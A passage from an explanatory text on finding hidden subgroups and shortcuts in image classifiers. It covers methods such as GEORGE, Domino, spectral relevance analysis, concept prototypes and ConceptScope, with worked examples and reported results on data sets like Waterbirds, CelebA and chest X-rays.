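2. Take each image's activations from the last hidden layer and reduce them to one or two numbers. These are either UMAP coordinates or a measure of how far the image lies on the right or wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary.
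3. Cluster each class separately, using the silhouette to choose between two and ten groups. With UMAP coordinates, also try dividing each group into five, and keep any small group that is more compact than the one it came from.
4. Train a new classifier to reduce the average loss of whichever cluster currently has the highest.

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answers are. Step 4 minimises

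max꜀ (1/*n*꜀) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

where *n*꜀ is the number of images in cluster *c* and the sum covers their losses ℓᵢ. Suppose that 900 outside views of caravans have an average loss of 0.1 and 100 inside views have 1.2. The overall average is 0.21. A change that raises the first figure to 0.2 and lowers the second to 0.6 would increase the overall average to 0.24, so ordinary training would reject it. GEORGE would accept it, because the worst cluster improves from 1.2 to 0.6.

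Sohoni and colleagues tested the method on four data sets with known subclasses. Waterbirds has land birds and water birds, 95 per cent of them in front of the matching background. U-MNIST asks whether a digit is below five, and most of the 8s are missing from it. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6 per cent of the blond people are men. ISIC has photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and almost half of the benign ones contain a coloured patch. The table shows results for the weakest subclass, using accuracy for the first three sets and ROC-AUC for ISIC:

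| Data | Weak subclass | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on the wrong background | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| U-MNIST | The digit 8 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| ISIC | Benign lesions without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| ISIC | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the first three sets, which seems acceptable given the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA.

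The result for CelebA is still poor compared with the 89.3 per cent reached by training with the true subclass labels. The clustering had mixed the blond men with many other people. The best matching cluster contained 88 per cent of the blond men, but they made up only 14 per cent of it. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered activations from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images. This produced a cluster that was 93 per cent blond men and raised the accuracy on blond men to 87.3 per cent. But BiT gave worse results on the other three data sets and never put the 8s in a cluster of their own. The silhouette did not help in deciding whether to use BiT, since it was lower for BiT even on CelebA, where BiT gave the better result.

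On ISIC, GEORGE separated lesions with and without a patch almost perfectly, and in most runs it also found the lesions that had needed a biopsy. But the retraining didn't work, and even training with the true subclass labels hardly improved the results, so Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify.

The number of clusters also affects accuracy on the weakest subclass. On U-MNIST, this accuracy was 95.0 per cent with two clusters per class, 96.3 per cent with five and 90.8 per cent with 100. A few unnecessary clusters do little harm, but many small ones can make the new classifier concentrate on meaningless groups.

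Even without retraining, the accuracy on the worst cluster can reveal that a classifier fails on one of the groups. On Waterbirds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on that cluster was 76.8 per cent, much closer to its true accuracy on the worst subclass (63.3 per cent) than its overall accuracy was (97.3 per cent). But this underestimated the problem, as it did on CelebA, because the cluster also contained images from easier subclasses.

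### Splits without failures and failures without splits

A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups even when they are clearly split. In the last layer, a class score changes only along certain directions, so two groups can be far apart in other directions and get the same scores. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with merged labels, airplanes and dogs, which shared a label, stayed in separate clusters even though the network classified all its training images correctly.

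Conversely, a group on which the classifier fails may not form a cluster. Sohoni and colleagues point out that if two subclasses had identical distributions of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies some difference in the activations, but the difference can be too small to produce separate clusters.

Suppose the classifier is right whenever an activation is above zero along one direction, and each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction. If accuracy is 95 per cent on one group and 50 per cent on the other, their centres are at about 1.64 and 0. The centres would have to be more than 2 apart to produce two peaks, so if the groups don't differ in any other direction, they form a single cluster despite the 45-point gap in accuracy. The weaker group is the part of that cluster closer to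 the decision boundary.

It is therefore best to measure the classifier's accuracy on every confirmed group, and to look through the misclassified photographs even if the class has only one group. The radiologist found the cases without drains by looking through the classifier's errors.

### Using errors to form the groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, brought the errors into the clustering itself. Domino fits a Gaussian mixture to an embedding of each image (a vector from a pretrained encoder such as CLIP), together with its label and the classifier's prediction. The likelihood of an image in a given group is the product

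*P*(embedding) × *P*(label)^γ × *P*(prediction)^γ

where γ sets how much the label and prediction count. Suppose that two shopfronts have identical embeddings, but the classifier calls one "grocery store" and the other "bakery". With γ = 0 they always belong to the same group. With a higher γ, the second shopfront may join other photographs that the classifier mistook for bakeries.

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case paired a model with a known subgroup on which the model did badly, because the subgroup was rare, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the model relied on. Domino identified the subgroup in 36 per cent of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give users a false sense of security.

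When they embedded photographs with the classifier's own activations instead of CLIP or BiT, the share of correct images among the ten most typical of a group fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The difference was much smaller for subgroups that broke a correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a background has to represent it. An atlas of the classifier's own activations may therefore reveal shortcuts well but rare or mislabelled kinds poorly. To find those kinds, it makes sense to cluster the same photographs with a second encoder as well.

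Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared several methods on four data sets with known failing groups. The scores below are for an ordinary network and give the share of correct images among the ten most typical of the best matching group:

| Data | Failing groups | K-means | GEORGE | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on the wrong background | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
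| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-Sum | Rare or unusually coloured pairs of digits | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Konforti and colleagues suggest that k-means does badly because it uses only the similarity of the activations and ignores the errors. Groups that look sensible can easily mix failures with successes.

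Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 0.78 and 1.00. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then derive the class from that list. The comparison somewhat favors CB-SLICE, because the Waterbirds concepts included the background, so the cause of the errors was already on the list. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that most benchmarks in this field, including Waterbirds and CelebA, test simplified correlations. A high score on them may not carry over to ordinary data.

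### Real images with unknown subclasses

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino that doesn't need class labels. They fitted 15 groups on one set of medical images and measured accuracy on another, which avoids exaggerating a gap by selecting and measuring it on the same data.

The first test used chest X-rays with two artificial marks added, a hospital tag and a pattern of bright lines, so that the true weak subgroups were known. Without any information about the marks, the method found groups whose accuracies were close to those of the true subgroups. Dividing the images by the lines alone missed most of the difference in accuracy.

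They then used unaltered images, whose subgroups were unknown. A network that detects an enlarged heart was around 90 per cent accurate on most groups, but below 60 per cent on some. Dividing the X-rays by recorded attributes such as age, sex or other illnesses revealed no groups with accuracy that low. For skin lesions, accuracy was only 5 per cent on one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant images.

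That last figure implies that at least 680 of the errors were false alarms about benign lesions, so it is less alarming than it looks. The method also uses the classifier's predictions to form the groups. Since malignant lesions are rare in this data set, almost any group of images that the classifier calls malignant will consist mainly of false alarms, whatever the images look like. Some of the gap may therefore come from the grouping, and the gap did widen as the predictions got more weight.

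Bissoto and colleagues checked whether the images in each group had anything visible in common. The skin lesion groups closely matched recorded features such as size and colour, while the chest X-ray groups did not match the recorded attributes. The X-ray groups may reflect something that nobody recorded, but a radiologist would have to look at the images to find out.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

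Searching for errors can't reveal a shortcut that gives correct answers on the test set. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found one by clustering explanations instead of activations. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that isn't a neural network, and was trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. It recognised horses with high accuracy, but about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag near the bottom edge, and the classifier was using the tag to recognise them.

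Spectral relevance analysis first computes a heatmap for each photograph that shows how much each pixel contributed to the class score. It passes the score backwards through the classifier and divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two inputs, the inputs get relevances of 4 and 2.

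The program then shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and shape and groups them by spectral clustering. The eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links between similar heatmaps help determine the number of groups. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the fourth suggests four groups.

For "horse", the groups showed that the classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on a tag in upright photographs, and on a tag in wide ones. The two tag groups reflect the same shortcut. They probably separated because the tag ends up in a different place when the program resizes the heatmap, so there are more groups than strategies.

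Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs, much like the patch tests on whales and sharks. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for a horse, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained on the same data.

That network also relied on a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added to make photographs square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

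### Prototypes for each class

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach from pixels to neurons. For each training photograph of a class, its method estimates how much every neuron in a layer contributed to the prediction. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these lists of contributions, one per photograph. The centre of each component is a prototype, which represents a typical way the network recognises the class.

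We can compare a new photograph's contributions with those of the nearest prototype. Suppose the prototype for "flamingo" has contributions of 4 from feathers, 3 from red and 1 from water, and a new photograph has 4, 1 and 3. The differences are 0, −2 and +2, so the network relied more on water and less on red than usual. If the new photograph's contributions are very unlikely under the whole mixture, the photograph is an outlier and worth checking.

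The prototypes revealed several problems in ImageNet. Tigers had their own prototype under "tiger cat", a label for a kind of domestic cat, and buses appeared under "passenger car". A prototype for "carton" depended on a faint Chinese watermark, and the network also used cats as evidence for cartons because many training photographs show cats sitting in them. It used blur as evidence for "Windsor tie" because many of the training photographs have a low resolution.

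Contributions also separated related classes better than activations. When Dreyer and colleagues assigned new photographs to one of eight similar animal classes, contributions scored 56 to 71 per cent across three networks, while average activations scored 25 to 42 per cent. This comparison doesn't test whether contributions also separate sub-concepts within a class better.

The user still has to choose the number of prototypes. The cats in cartons first appeared as a cluster of outliers and got their own prototype only when the researchers increased the number. More prototypes describe a class in finer detail, but they are less stable across samples of the data.

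### Biases in the training photographs

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) look for possible shortcuts in a data set before anyone trains a classifier on it. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP activations and sort its dictionary entries for each class into three kinds. Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, context concepts merely appear with it, and bias concepts are context concepts that appear unusually often. For example, about 75 per cent of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15 per cent were taken underwater.

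To separate targets from context, the method hides the part of the photograph where a concept appears and then, separately, hides everything else. It compares how well the label fits each version according to CLIP. Suppose that "sea turtle" has a score of 0.30 for the full photograph:

| Concept | Score without it | Score with only it | Necessity | Sufficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
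| Shell | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.50 | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Beach | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.29 = 1.03 | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.72 |

The shell would probably count as a target and the beach as context. The threshold depends on the scores of the other concepts in the class.

Choi and Lim tested whether their method could retrieve images with a known bias. On the hardest version of NICO++, a set of images of objects in varied surroundings, 74 per cent of the ten images their method ranked highest were correct, compared with 24 per cent for Domino. Their method also found unrecorded associations in ImageNet, such as mannequins with necklaces.

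A classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a bias in the data. To check, Choi and Lim divided the test photographs of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. Photographs with a strong target and weak bias came second, so the classifiers evidently depended more on the object than on its usual surroundings. The group in which both were weak may also contain small or partly hidden objects, which are hard to recognise against any background.

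The method can find only what CLIP represents, and its masks are too coarse for small objects. A sparse autoencoder can also divide a concept among several entries, so a single "beach" entry may miss some beaches.

### What to do with a confirmed group

A failing group often differs from the rest of its class in more than one way, so it is worth looking for the cause before choosing a remedy. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that classifiers were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This remained true after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age, which they might otherwise have blamed for the errors.

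If the group consists of mislabeled photographs, as with the tigers, the labels can be corrected. Sohoni and colleagues note that clusters make this faster, because a person can inspect a few examples from each cluster instead of every photograph. More detailed labels can also help. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) trained a system with annotations inside the X-rays to reduce confounding.

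New photographs are the better remedy if the group is rare. Konforti and colleagues found groups in which their model recognised every concept correctly but still chose the wrong class, typically because the combination was rare in training. Only about 1.5 per cent of the men in CelebA had blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22 per cent of the women. More photographs of such men should help. In another group, the model mistook some 3s for 2s, so it needs more varied pictures of 3s.

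Removing the images that contain a shortcut can also keep a classifier from relying on it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed without images that contained a chest drain, and both reached an ROC-AUC above 0.94. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.77 on CXR14, because the patients and annotations were different, but they show that a system can detect a pneumothorax well without the drain as a clue.

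Reweighting, as in the last step of GEORGE, needs no new photographs. It suits groups that the classifier often gets wrong because they are rare, and it works best when the group labels are accurate. On CelebA, training with the true group labels raised accuracy on blond men from 40.3 to 89.3 per cent but lowered overall accuracy from 95.7 to 92.8 per cent. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Reweighting barely helped with the harder skin lesions in ISIC, where better images or a different model may be needed.

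A split needs no repair if the classifier is equally accurate on every group and uses no shortcut. Even an accuracy gap may be harmless. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the poor results for degenerative joint disease unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding. Publishing the accuracy for each group is still sensible. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals for every subgroup, so that a hospital with a different mix of patients can judge whether the gap matters there.
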